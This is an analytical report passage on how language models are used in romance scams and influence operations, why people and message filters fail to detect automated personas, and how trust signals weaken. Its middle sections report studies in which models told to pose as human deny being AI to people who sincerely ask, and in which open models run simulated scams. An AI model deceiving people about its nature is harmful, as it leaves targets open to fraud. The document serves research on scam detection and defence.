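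### How consistent a persona has to be

The effect of forgiveness is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose that a persona has a 2% chance each day of making a slip that could expose it, and that every slip ends the relationship. The chance of surviving any one day is 0.98, so the share of personas still intact after 30 days is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

or 55%. Now suppose that targets forgive nine slips in ten. The daily chance of a fatal slip falls to 0.2%, and the share rises to

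$$0.998^{30} \approx 0.94$$

or 94%. The gap widens over time:

| Slips that targets forgive | Intact after 7 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 55% | 30% |
| Half | 93% | 74% | 55% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 94% | 89% |

Nobody has measured the daily risk that a persona will be exposed, and existing trials are too small to settle it. Twenty-two participants over seven days provide 154 days of conversation. Even if none of them had exposed the model, the true daily risk could have been as high as about 1.9%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, only 56% of personas would last a month, so a persona that seems reliable for a week could still often fail over the length of a real courtship.

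The calculation also assumes that every day carries the same risk. But an agent's record of the conversation grows longer and leaves out more, which should make slips more common. The target's affection also grows, which probably makes them more forgiving. A target may also tolerate one forgotten name but not a third, so each slip could make them less tolerant of the next.

In this example, excuses that cover nine slips in ten help an operator as much as software that prevents nine in ten. The persona only has to be consistent enough for this particular target, who may be fond of it and is used to forgetful people. The operator can also accept losing some targets, since a failed conversation is easy to replace. A relative who read the whole chat in one evening would probably be harder to convince, because they would see the second introduction, the forgotten name and the change of home town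 within a few hours and have no wish to excuse them.

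## How scam networks and influence operations use these methods

Scam networks use language models every day, mostly to help human workers write to more people in more languages. There is much less evidence that models run whole frauds by themselves. Most evidence about how scammers use models comes from people who have worked in scam compounds and from AI companies that have closed scammers' accounts, and each group sees only part of the business.

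### What insiders describe

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most of the 115 low-level workers were trafficking survivors. The other 30 insiders held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work.

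Workers mainly used language models to polish rough drafts, for example to sound like an upper-class professional, to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and to draft replies. They generated these replies from the target's latest messages or the whole chat, then copied them into the conversation. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

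Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described more ambitious uses of a model, such as generating varied opening messages or helping one worker answer several targets at once. None of the interviewees reported a model handling the entire trust-building stage or a complete fraud.

In the Myanmar scam division that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Models could take over much of this work because it consists almost entirely of scripted text. The other 13% of the staff extracted the money, managed the division, laundered the proceeds and ran the technical systems. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

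Insiders said syndicates leave extraction to senior staff because a mistake at this stage can waste weeks of preparation, and because someone has to improvise when a target resists. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if models take over the earlier stages.

### Software for compounds

Some compounds buy software with language models already built in. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates security threats, examines two sets of commercial tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. Between them, the tools translate over 100 languages, write automatic replies on about 15 platforms, and record each target's progress so that workers can hand targets over to each other. One includes a role-play chatbot that remembers facts about an occupation, which could help a worker with little education pose as a technical expert.

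The tools also monitor workers by generating reports on their behaviour and tracking emotional changes in targets' replies, probably so that managers can tell who is meeting their quotas. This makes coerced labour more productive and easier to control, which gives syndicates a reason to keep using coerced workers. C4ADS based its analysis largely on program code and advertising, which show what the tools can do but not how often compounds use each function.

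The records of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, give an idea of the scale. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each target fall in love. According to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, he chatted with more than 100 people at once and targeted about 50,000 in a month. Even if he worked twelve hours every day, that is about 26 seconds per person, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message. The total therefore shows how many people he could reach but gives little indication of how many relationships he could maintain.

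### Three operations that OpenAI shut down

In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted and then sent them to Telegram. There, automated software handled part of the conversation and human workers using ChatGPT handled the rest. Once a target seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for increasingly expensive "missions".

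The agency automated first contact and some of the emotional conversation, while people using ChatGPT got the money from victims. This fits the division of labour that insiders expect. But the fraud relied more on sexual interest and paid tasks than on a long courtship, so the case does not show that software can sustain a relationship for weeks.

A second network, probably based in or near Poipet, Cambodia, relied more on people. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), it ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its workers used ChatGPT to develop personas, translate messages, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. They also used it to advertise "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals, so the network had evidently not replaced its human chatters with software.

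Influence operations use false personas to make a political message seem to come from ordinary people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers and clerks, and urged a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to criticise the country. One of their work reports recommended building trustworthy personas with believable daily lives.

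Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no engagement, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. The operators mostly wrote short comments for strangers, which gave them few chances to build rapport or learn what a particular reader believed. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees criticism of them.

Good text did not guarantee an audience in other operations either, and operators still had to get it in front of people. OpenAI's February report describes a batch of AI-generated posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. It also credits targeted advertising with much of the response to the fake dating agency.

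In all three operations, people chose the purpose, the audience and the false identities. These cases are evidence of how people use models to deceive, but not of whether a model would deceive strangers without being told to.

### What a provider can and cannot see

A company that runs a model can see what users send to the model and what it writes back. Scammers reveal a lot when they paste in targets' messages, translate instructions from their supervisors and ask for help with staff reports. Some members of the dating network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

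The provider usually can't see whether anyone received a message, how they reacted or whether they paid. The dating network's own messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. It also couldn't verify claims by members of the Poipet network that victims were losing thousands of dollars. Workers who must meet quotas may exaggerate their results.

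A scammer's individual requests also look much like legitimate ones. Translating an affectionate message is a normal use of a chatbot, and the fraud may be obvious only to someone who sees one worker send similar messages to fifty people under a false name.

Commercial scam software can hide this pattern because many workers' requests may reach the provider through the software company's account. C4ADS found that one tool could connect to more than 20 models and providers, so its users could easily switch if one cut them off. C4ADS suggests that AI companies verify customers' identities before letting them connect software to a model. That would not help with open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use.

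Outsiders often supply the missing information. OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after a tip from WhatsApp. It also banned three accounts because of information from the Associated Press, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. A messaging company can see which accounts contact many strangers, and an AI company can see some of the text being written for them. Either company may miss a fraud that would be clear from their combined records.

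### When a target is worth pursuing

A conversation is worth an operator's while if the expected payment exceeds the cost:

$$p \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the target will pay, *L* is the amount the target would lose and *C* is the cost of the conversation. If *L* is $5,000, a conversation that costs $100 breaks even when *p* is 2%, or one in 50, while one that costs $2 breaks even when *p* is 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

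In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains why some fraudsters tell stories that most people immediately recognise as a scam. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts an exchange that takes the fraudster's time. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune discourages people who would have become suspicious later, so those who still reply are more likely to pay.

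In Herley's model, pursuing everyone is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

where *d* is the share of people who would pay and *G* is the profit from each of them after the cost of the conversation. Since *G* + *C* equals *L*, this is the earlier rule applied to a whole population. When too few people would pay, the operator has to select targets, and any imperfect method of selection will miss some of those who would have paid.

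The effect of a lower cost is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine 100,000 people, of whom 100 would each lose $5,000 if an operator pursued them. The operator scores everyone by how promising they look. As in one of Herley's examples, someone who would pay gets a higher score than someone who would not 90% of the time. The operator then pursues everyone above whichever score brings the most profit. Herley's formulas give these results:

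| Cost of each conversation | Pursued and would pay | Pursued but would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 22 | about 510 |
| $2 | 92 | about 34,400 |

The number of victims rises about fourfold, and the number of people drawn into a deceptive conversation rises about 65-fold. Most of the additional people drawn in lose no money, but they may still spend weeks confiding in an invented person. The additional victims are people whom scammers used to exclude when they selected targets more strictly.

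This example assumes that a $2 conversation works as well as a $100 one. It also leaves out advertising, false accounts and the senior staff who extract the money. Those staff could become the bottleneck, because cheaper conversations would send them more targets.

### Whether coerced labour is still cheaper

In interviews from late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. In *Cheap Date?* (2026), Francis, Bright and Gallacher tested this claim by having AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment and comparing the cost with that of scam-centre labour.

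They found that mid-sized open models could do the work for less than a tenth of the cost. Very small models could not run the scams independently, and the safeguards of the leading commercial models held. With a 90% saving, the $100 conversation would cost $10, and the operator would break even if one target in 500 paid.

Insiders use ChatGPT daily despite its safeguards, probably because a worker who wants one message translated need not reveal much, whereas an agent running an entire scam needs instructions that make its purpose clear. If so, commercial safeguards obstruct full automation more than the partial automation that compounds already use.

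The model behind CHATTERBOX, the system that posed as fraud victims, cost about $2 a day. The system talked with 568 scammers over seven weeks, which comes to about 17 cents per scammer. A real operation would probably cost more, because many of those conversations were short and the figure leaves out the researchers who reviewed the messages. Even so, the cost of generating text is no longer a serious obstacle.

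Cheaper conversations lower a scammer's cost per victim only if they remain persuasive enough. An agent that cost a tenth as much as a worker but convinced a tenth as many targets would have the same cost per victim. A simulation cannot measure how many real people would pay. The week-long texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues gives no sign that models are that much less persuasive than people, although the people it compared them with were not professional scammers.

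The insiders may also have been thinking of a different cost, that of sending more messages. A syndicate that already has a building, guards and a captive workforce spends little more to send another thousand. Someone starting a new operation has to count the full cost of running a compound, so software looks much cheaper. Existing syndicates could therefore have good reason to keep their workers while newcomers choose automation.

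### What the loss figures count

No official figure measures how much money people lose to automated conversation. The closest US figures for 2025 count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, investment fraud | Complaints classified as investment fraud | $8.65 billion |
| FBI, confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 complaints | $929 million |
| FBI, AI-related | 22,364 complaints of any type that refer to AI | $893 million |
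| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), romance scams | More than 70,000 reports | $1.47 billion |

The first two rows and the number of AI-related complaints come from the FBI (2026) and a brochure by its complaint centre. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports the AI-related losses. The FTC figure appears in an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (2026).

Adding these amounts together would count some losses twice. A complaint that refers to AI also belongs to a crime type such as investment fraud, and a victim may report the same loss to both agencies. Romance-baiting is particularly hard to count because a case could be classified as either romance or investment fraud.

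AI-related complaints accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI. The true share could be much higher, because victims who never suspect that a model wrote the messages have no reason to mention AI. But some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster advertised an "AI trading" scheme, even if a person wrote every message.

Many victims never report their losses. According to ABC News, the FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, about 16 times the $12.5 billion that people reported that year.

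Losses in the FBI's romance scam figures average about $40,000 per complaint. At that amount, a scammer who spends $100 on each conversation would break even if one target in 400 paid, compared with one in 50 if the loss were $5,000. The typical loss is likely to be lower than $40,000, because a few very large losses probably raise the average and people who lose small sums may not report them.

### How far automation has gone

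Most of the evidence from large networks suggests that AI adds to existing methods. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concludes that most of the scammers the company caught were fitting AI into schemes they already ran, with translation among the most common uses. In one case, AI made the old trick of using fake enthusiasts easier to carry out in another language. A target who joined an investment group saw half a dozen people discussing their trades, but the scammers had written every part and used the model to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

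Syndicates also continue to build compounds for human workers, whom they presumably expect to need for some time. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025.

Gressel and colleagues nevertheless regard full automation as inevitable. Software can work in many languages at once, and police cannot raid it as they can a scam compound. Some syndicates already employ AI specialists, and the researchers had seen first contact and early trust-building become more automated over the previous year. Insiders had described cost as the main obstacle, and the lower costs in *Cheap Date?* remove it.

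A case from September 2026 suggests that some operators have gone further than the compounds. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that Anthropic found scammers who had used AI to create the dating apps as well as the people on them. More than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. Contact was automated on a large scale, but these figures don't show how attached anyone became to a persona or whether human scammers stepped in to take the money.

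The gradual view describes the large compounds well, but the evidence for it could miss fully automated fraud. Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and most had been trafficked. A fully automated fraud would have no trafficked workers to interview, and if it used an open model, it would not appear in OpenAI's records either. A few people with rented computers could be running such a fraud now, and its victims would probably report it as an ordinary romance or investment scam.

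## Why people and message filters fail to recognise automated contact

People find it hard to tell a language model from a person by text even when they know that one of their chat partners is a machine, and most targets have no such warning. Software that scans messages usually checks them one at a time, so it can miss a long courtship in which almost every message is harmless by itself.

### Judges who knew that one partner was a machine

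In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 such games with 126 students in San Diego and 158 members of an online research panel. Judges messaged both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models received background on the study and a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation. They later ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each.

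The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Persona | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

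Judges mistook GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human in 73% of games, so they would have been right more often by always choosing the other partner. The model differed from real people, but judges took the differences as signs of a human. GPT-5's lead over real people was of borderline statistical significance, but judges who had three times as long still could not identify the person more often than by chance.

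Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by citing the partner's writing style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Questions about the weather or human experiences helped least, perhaps because models learn from so much writing about these subjects. Verdicts were more accurate when judges considered how a partner handled questions, or noticed that it lacked knowledge any AI would have. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would judge well.

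Writing style misled judges even more clearly in a Finnish test. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 36 judges questioned a person and the model and compared their answers. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true accuracy could be as high as 64%, but the researchers found no sign that the extra time or the language helped them.

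When Finnish judges relied on language to tell a human from a model, wrong judgements exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. One judge mistook the model's answer for the human's because it had a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Judges did better with questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models, where right judgements were 29 points ahead, but this result comes from 24 judgements and narrowly misses statistical significance.

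The Finnish test also bears on how much skill an operator needs. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models could appear human but seemed less able to work out how to do so. People had written the persona in his experiments. Segersven and Henttonen instead gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that participants received and had it write its own instructions. They added only a limit on the length of its answers, and the model passed.

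### Why targets do not suspect a machine

Unlike judges in these games, who can compare a machine with a real person side by side, a target usually has only one partner. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game closer to that situation, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Although the players knew they were supposed to look for a model, they identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and only 60% of the time when it was a model.

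Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, examined what people assume when nobody mentions AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to rate its sender. They told one group that the sender had written the email, another that AI had written it, and a third that AI might have been involved. They told the rest nothing about AI.

If people took the possibility of AI into account, their impression of an uncertain sender should be a weighted average:

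$$I_U = p_H I_H + p_{AI} I_{AI}$$

Here *I*ᴴ is the reader's impression of a sender who wrote the message alone, *I*ᴬᴵ is her impression of one who had AI write it, and each *p* is her estimate of how likely that case is. Suppose she would give the first sender 8 points out of 10 and the second 4. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, she should give a sender who might be either 6.

Participants who heard nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if a person had written the message. Those who knew that AI might be involved still rated the sender too generously. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, so they knew that people do this but evidently didn't think of it when they read someone else's email. In the imaginary scenarios, the sender was always a real person who might have had help from AI, so the experiment shows a lack of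 suspicion about AI writing in general. Suspecting that no person exists presumably takes a further step.

Conversations on an Indian crisis helpline suggest that people rarely ask unprompted whether they are talking to an AI. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a model to search 75,777 WhatsApp chats for signs that the client suspected AI. They found such signs in 1.5% of chats, though the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. It has probably risen further as more people have used chatbots.

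All the counsellors were human and the helpline did not allow them to use AI, so almost all of these suspicions were wrong. Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many chats. Others became suspicious when counsellors left questions unanswered, repeated themselves, wrote impersonally or took a long time to reply. An overworked person with several chats open does all of this, whereas a language model tends to answer promptly and respond to every point. Someone who relies on these signs may therefore be more likely to suspect a tired scam worker than an automated persona.

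### Recognition after the fact

In the week-long texting trial by Gressel and colleagues, 20 of 22 participants picked out the AI once they learned there was one. The researchers attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious after learning of it. They think participants went back over oddities they had overlooked or explained away and now saw them as clear signs of a machine.

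Hindsight bias can explain why participants might feel that they had known all along. It cannot explain why they chose the right partner, because the researchers had told them only that one of the two was an AI. If the conversations had contained no useful evidence, each participant would have had an even chance of choosing correctly, and the probability of at least 20 correct answers would have been

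$$\frac{231 + 22 + 1}{2^{22}} \approx 0.00006$$

or about 6 in 100,000. The numbers above the line count the ways in which 20, 21 or all 22 participants could be right. So the evidence was real, and participants had not used it until they learned that one partner was an AI.

This seems to conflict with the Turing tests, whose judges also knew that one partner was an AI and did no better than chance. The most likely reason is that a week of texting gives a model far more opportunities to make mistakes than 15 minutes does. The models and personas also differed, and the human partners in the trial were following a plan instead of trying to prove they were human.

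The result suggests that prompting a target to look back over a long conversation could help them recognise an AI. But someone who checks a real friendship for signs of AI will also find forgotten details and oddly kind messages, most of them written by a person.

### Asking whether someone is an AI

Many people avoid directly asking whether they are talking to an AI, according to *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It presents 3,152 responses from people in 49 countries who imagined an ambiguous conversation and wrote or recorded what they would say to find out whether their partner was an AI. People asked outright in only 31% of the responses. They asked about the partner's life in another 18%, requested something like a video call in 11%, and did not clearly test the partner's identity in 37%. They asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the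 question could offend a real match. Judges in the Turing tests asked in only 19% of games, even though they risked nothing by doing so.

Asking whether a contact is an AI helps only if the model answers truthfully. Gressel and colleagues found that models available in 2025 never disclosed that they were AI when instructed to pose as human. *RealityTest*, which includes newer models, found more varied results. When given a role but no instruction about disclosure, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in 92% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 (a 2026 model) in 66% and the older GPT-4o in 13%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, and models disclosed less often in scam and dating scenarios than in customer service.

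These rates fell sharply when the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to hide the truth. The six most forthcoming text and speech models then disclosed in only 3% to 27% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5% with the instruction. Models released since then may behave differently.

A denial is therefore weak evidence. If between 3% and 27% of such personas would admit to being an AI, then 73% to 97% would not. Suppose that a real person never claims to be a machine. Hearing no admission then multiplies the odds that the partner is an AI by

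$$\frac{P(\text{no admission} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{no admission} \mid \text{human})} = 0.73 \text{ to } 0.97$$

A target who thought a contact was equally likely to be a person or a machine should, after a denial, still put the chance of a machine between 42% and 49%. An admission would nearly settle the matter, so it is worth asking whether the contact is a machine, as long as the target doesn't treat "no" as proof. But people do seem to find a denial comforting. When helpline counsellors assured suspicious clients that they were human, 55% of the clients became less suspicious and 28% moved on to something else, according to Shah and colleagues. The counsellors were telling the truth, but their clients couldn't check, and an automated persona can send the same words.

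Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, argue that developers should train models to say they are AI whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever their other instructions. Simply adding a rule to disclose worked poorly in their tests, where disclosure stayed below 25% when the rule competed with an instruction to hide this. Training could make the behaviour harder to remove from models that companies run on their own computers. But an operator who downloads an open model can retrain it, and the method doesn't help a target who never thinks to ask.

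### Why test questions go out of date

A target could set a task that is easy for people and hard for models, rather than ask for the truth. Gressel and colleagues suggest certain counting and spatial puzzles. In the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried to make their partner abandon its instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway, so the tactics may not fully explain their accuracy.

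Any particular question for detecting AI becomes less useful as models improve. In 2024, models often miscounted the letters in a word, and people widely shared letter-counting questions as a way to catch them. Later models that reason in steps or run a short program usually count correctly. Publishing a test also makes it fail sooner, because developers work on known failures and operators can prepare for them. Similarly, Gausen and colleagues reject a universal "safe phrase" that would make any AI identify itself, because attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore.

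The same answer can suggest a person in one period and a machine in another. Turing imagined judges asking about chess and poetry, and in 1950 a good answer would have seemed human. Today a fast, polished answer suggests a machine, while ignorance seems human, but these cues stop working once operators instruct their models to show less knowledge.

Test questions also fail when a person and a model share the work, as they do in the scam compounds that insiders describe. A worker who pastes drafts from a chatbot can answer the questions himself, so the target learns that a human is involved but not what he wants. An honest stranger may also refuse a strange test or get it wrong.

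### Filters that read one message at a time

Developers can run messages through a content filter, a program that looks for harmful text such as threats or hate speech. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on conversations written by GPT-4.1, with 250 of each type. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, and human experts checked a sample of them. The filters examined each message separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if any message in it was flagged.

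| Type of conversation | Flagged by Meta's filter | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Meta's filter caught nearly all the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, but flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations. The researchers inspected the romance-baiting messages that the filters flagged and found no correct detections. For example, OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

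OpenAI's 18.8% may look like partial success, but the length of the conversations could account for it. Seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day comes to roughly 280 turns. If a filter wrongly flags 0.074% of harmless messages, or about one in 1,350, the chance of at least one false alarm in 280 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00074)^{280} \approx 0.19$$

An honest courtship of the same length would then set off the filter just as often. A moderator who opened a wrongly flagged chat might still notice the fraud, but only by reading far beyond the flagged message.

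OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so it is unsurprising that they missed fraud of every type. The conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money. The test shows that common filters don't detect trust-building, but not whether a program designed to detect it could.

Such a program would need to see more than one message. "Did you sleep well?" and "My uncle taught me how to invest" are harmless on their own, as is a colleague's request to switch to another app. The combination is worrying when all three come within a fortnight from someone the target has never met. Suppose that a request to change apps, repeated excuses for not meeting and talk of investment profits are each three times as common in scams as in honest conversations. None of them justifies an alarm alone, but if they occur independently, all three together multiply the odds of a scam by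 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The true figure would be lower because real signs overlap. For example, someone who lives abroad has an honest reason both to change apps and to put off meeting.

### Reading the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend detectors that follow a conversation over time and look for a pattern, such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. The 18,648 simulated scams in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* suggest that such patterns exist. Models playing scammers repeatedly claimed authority, created urgency, built rapport and tried to move to another channel. Models playing victims tended to check claims independently, stall, or refuse to switch channels. They explicitly identified the scam in 33% to 38% of conversations, depending on the language, and fell for it in 4% to 5%.

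These conversations lasted at most ten turns, and the study did not test a detector. A scam that takes a month may show none of these patterns in its first ten messages. Real scams appear harder to follow. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,573 conversational scams from nearly 178,000 user reports. They found that current models recognise some signs of a scam but struggle to track how the risk grows from one turn to the next.

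*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a version of its detector that read conversations as a whole raised its first alarm at turn 5 on average, compared with turn 8 for a version that read single messages, which suggests that context helps. In a separate test, the detector caught all 83 scams, half of them by the sixth turn, but the test included no honest conversations, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The honest conversations in the paper's other tests came from general collections of dialogue, so those tests did not measure how often the detector would flag an honest stranger on the kind of app where scammers look for targets.

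Other systems from 2026 use the context in narrower settings:

- *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot for the messaging app LINE. Users send it part of a conversation or describe what has happened to them, and a model sorts it into one of seven stages of a romance scam.
- *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) presents a system for customer-service conversations that withholds judgement while a customer's story is unremarkable and names a type of scam once there is evidence for one. The paper also links more than 30% of reported scams to larger campaigns, one with 3,809 cases, because scammers reuse their resources. Comparing many conversations can therefore reveal a fraud that looks innocent in any one of them.
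- *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) leaves the decision to the reader. It reports that thirty participants recognised scams more accurately with hints about how closely the two sides matched each other in wording and meaning.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm, because scams are rare among all the conversations it reads. Suppose that one chat in 10,000 is a scam, and that a detector flags 90% of scams and 1% of honest chats. In a million chats, it would produce these results:

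| | Chats | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 90 |
| Honest chats | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged chats are scams:

$$\frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx \frac{1}{112}$$

About one in 112 chats the detector flags is a scam. The rest are ordinary conversations involving couples, friends and customers. Blocking every flagged chat would interrupt about 10,000 of these conversations to stop 90 scams.

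Catching more scams would barely make the detector's flags more reliable, because even if it caught all 100, only one flag in 101 would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector flagged 0.1% of honest chats, one flag in 12 would be correct, and at 0.01%, about one in two would be. Showing that a false-alarm rate is that low takes a large test. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in 30,000 honest chats could have a true rate as high as 0.01%, at 95% confidence. None of the published tests of scam detectors described here comes close to establishing such a rate.

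A platform can also make its flags more accurate by checking only conversations that are more likely to be scams. In the earlier example, three warning signs multiplied the odds by 27, which would raise the share of scams from one in 10,000 to about one in 370. If further selection produced a group in which one chat in 100 was a scam, nearly half of the original detector's flags would be correct. But the platform would miss every scam outside that group, including those whose operators had learned to avoid the warning signs.

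The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If only one flag in 112 is correct, freezing every flagged account would be indefensible, but a short reminder never to invest on the advice of someone met only online would do little harm to the 111 people wrongly flagged. However, people learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong, and a target in love has more reason than most to think this one is wrong.

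### Conversations that platforms cannot read

A detector that needs the whole conversation often cannot get it, because operators move targets from the first platform to an app with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the messages. The company that runs the first platform has only a friendly opening that breaks off after a few days, while the app's operator can tell that an account contacts many strangers but cannot read what it writes to them.

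An attempt to move the conversation to another channel is a warning sign, and often the last one that the first platform can observe. More than 80% of the simulated scams in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* included such an attempt. Honest people also exchange numbers once they like each other, so a platform that treated every such request as fraud would have the same problem of false alarms.

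Software on the target's phone could read messages after the phone decrypts them, without sending them to anyone. But people would have to accept a program that reads their private conversations and stores weeks of them. A service like the LINE chatbot avoids constant monitoring because users choose what to submit. However, it can help only people who already have doubts, and many targets have no doubts after weeks of kindness without any mention of money.

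## Why identity checks and trust signals lose their force

A target who doubts an online contact can ask for a photograph, a document or a video call. These are trust signals, which people take as evidence that a contact is genuine. They are useful only while they are much harder for deceivers to produce than for honest people. AI has made many of them easy to fake, and a false identity can also pass a check with a real person's help.

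### What makes a signal informative

According to *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft from MIT, a signal is reliable if it is worth sending truthfully but not worth faking. Lifting a 200-pound weight is good evidence of strength because a weak person cannot do it. A wedding ring is weaker evidence of marriage because an unmarried person can wear one.

In symbols, a signal separates honest people from deceivers when

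$$c_H < G_H \quad \text{and} \quad c_D > G_D$$

Here *c* is what the sender gives up to send the signal, and *G* is what the sender expects to gain from being trusted. The subscript *H* stands for an honest person and *D* for a deceiver.

Sometimes the signal costs everyone the same and only the gains differ. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, analyse a game in which trustworthy people expect to deal with the same partner again and cheats want a single large gain. A signal of cost *c* separates them if

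$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} - P > c > T - P$$

*R* is the profit from each honest deal, *δ* is the trustworthy person's chance of another deal after each one, *T* is the gain from cheating once, and *P* is what either gets without trust. A supplier who earns $100 per order and has a 95% chance of a further order each time can expect to earn 100 / 0.05 = $2,000 by dealing honestly. If a cheat could take $500 and disappear, and *P* is zero, a guarantee that costs $1,000 to provide is worthwhile only for the honest supplier.

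Most trust signals between strangers online, such as sending a holiday photograph or turning on a camera, cost an honest person almost nothing, so their value depends on how much a deceiver must spend to fake them. If one target in 50 pays $5,000, an operator expects $100 from each target. A proof that costs $150 per target to fake would make the fraud unprofitable, but one that costs $15 would not. If the operator can reuse the same $15 forgery on 50 targets, the cost falls to 30 cents per target.

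### How faking became cheap

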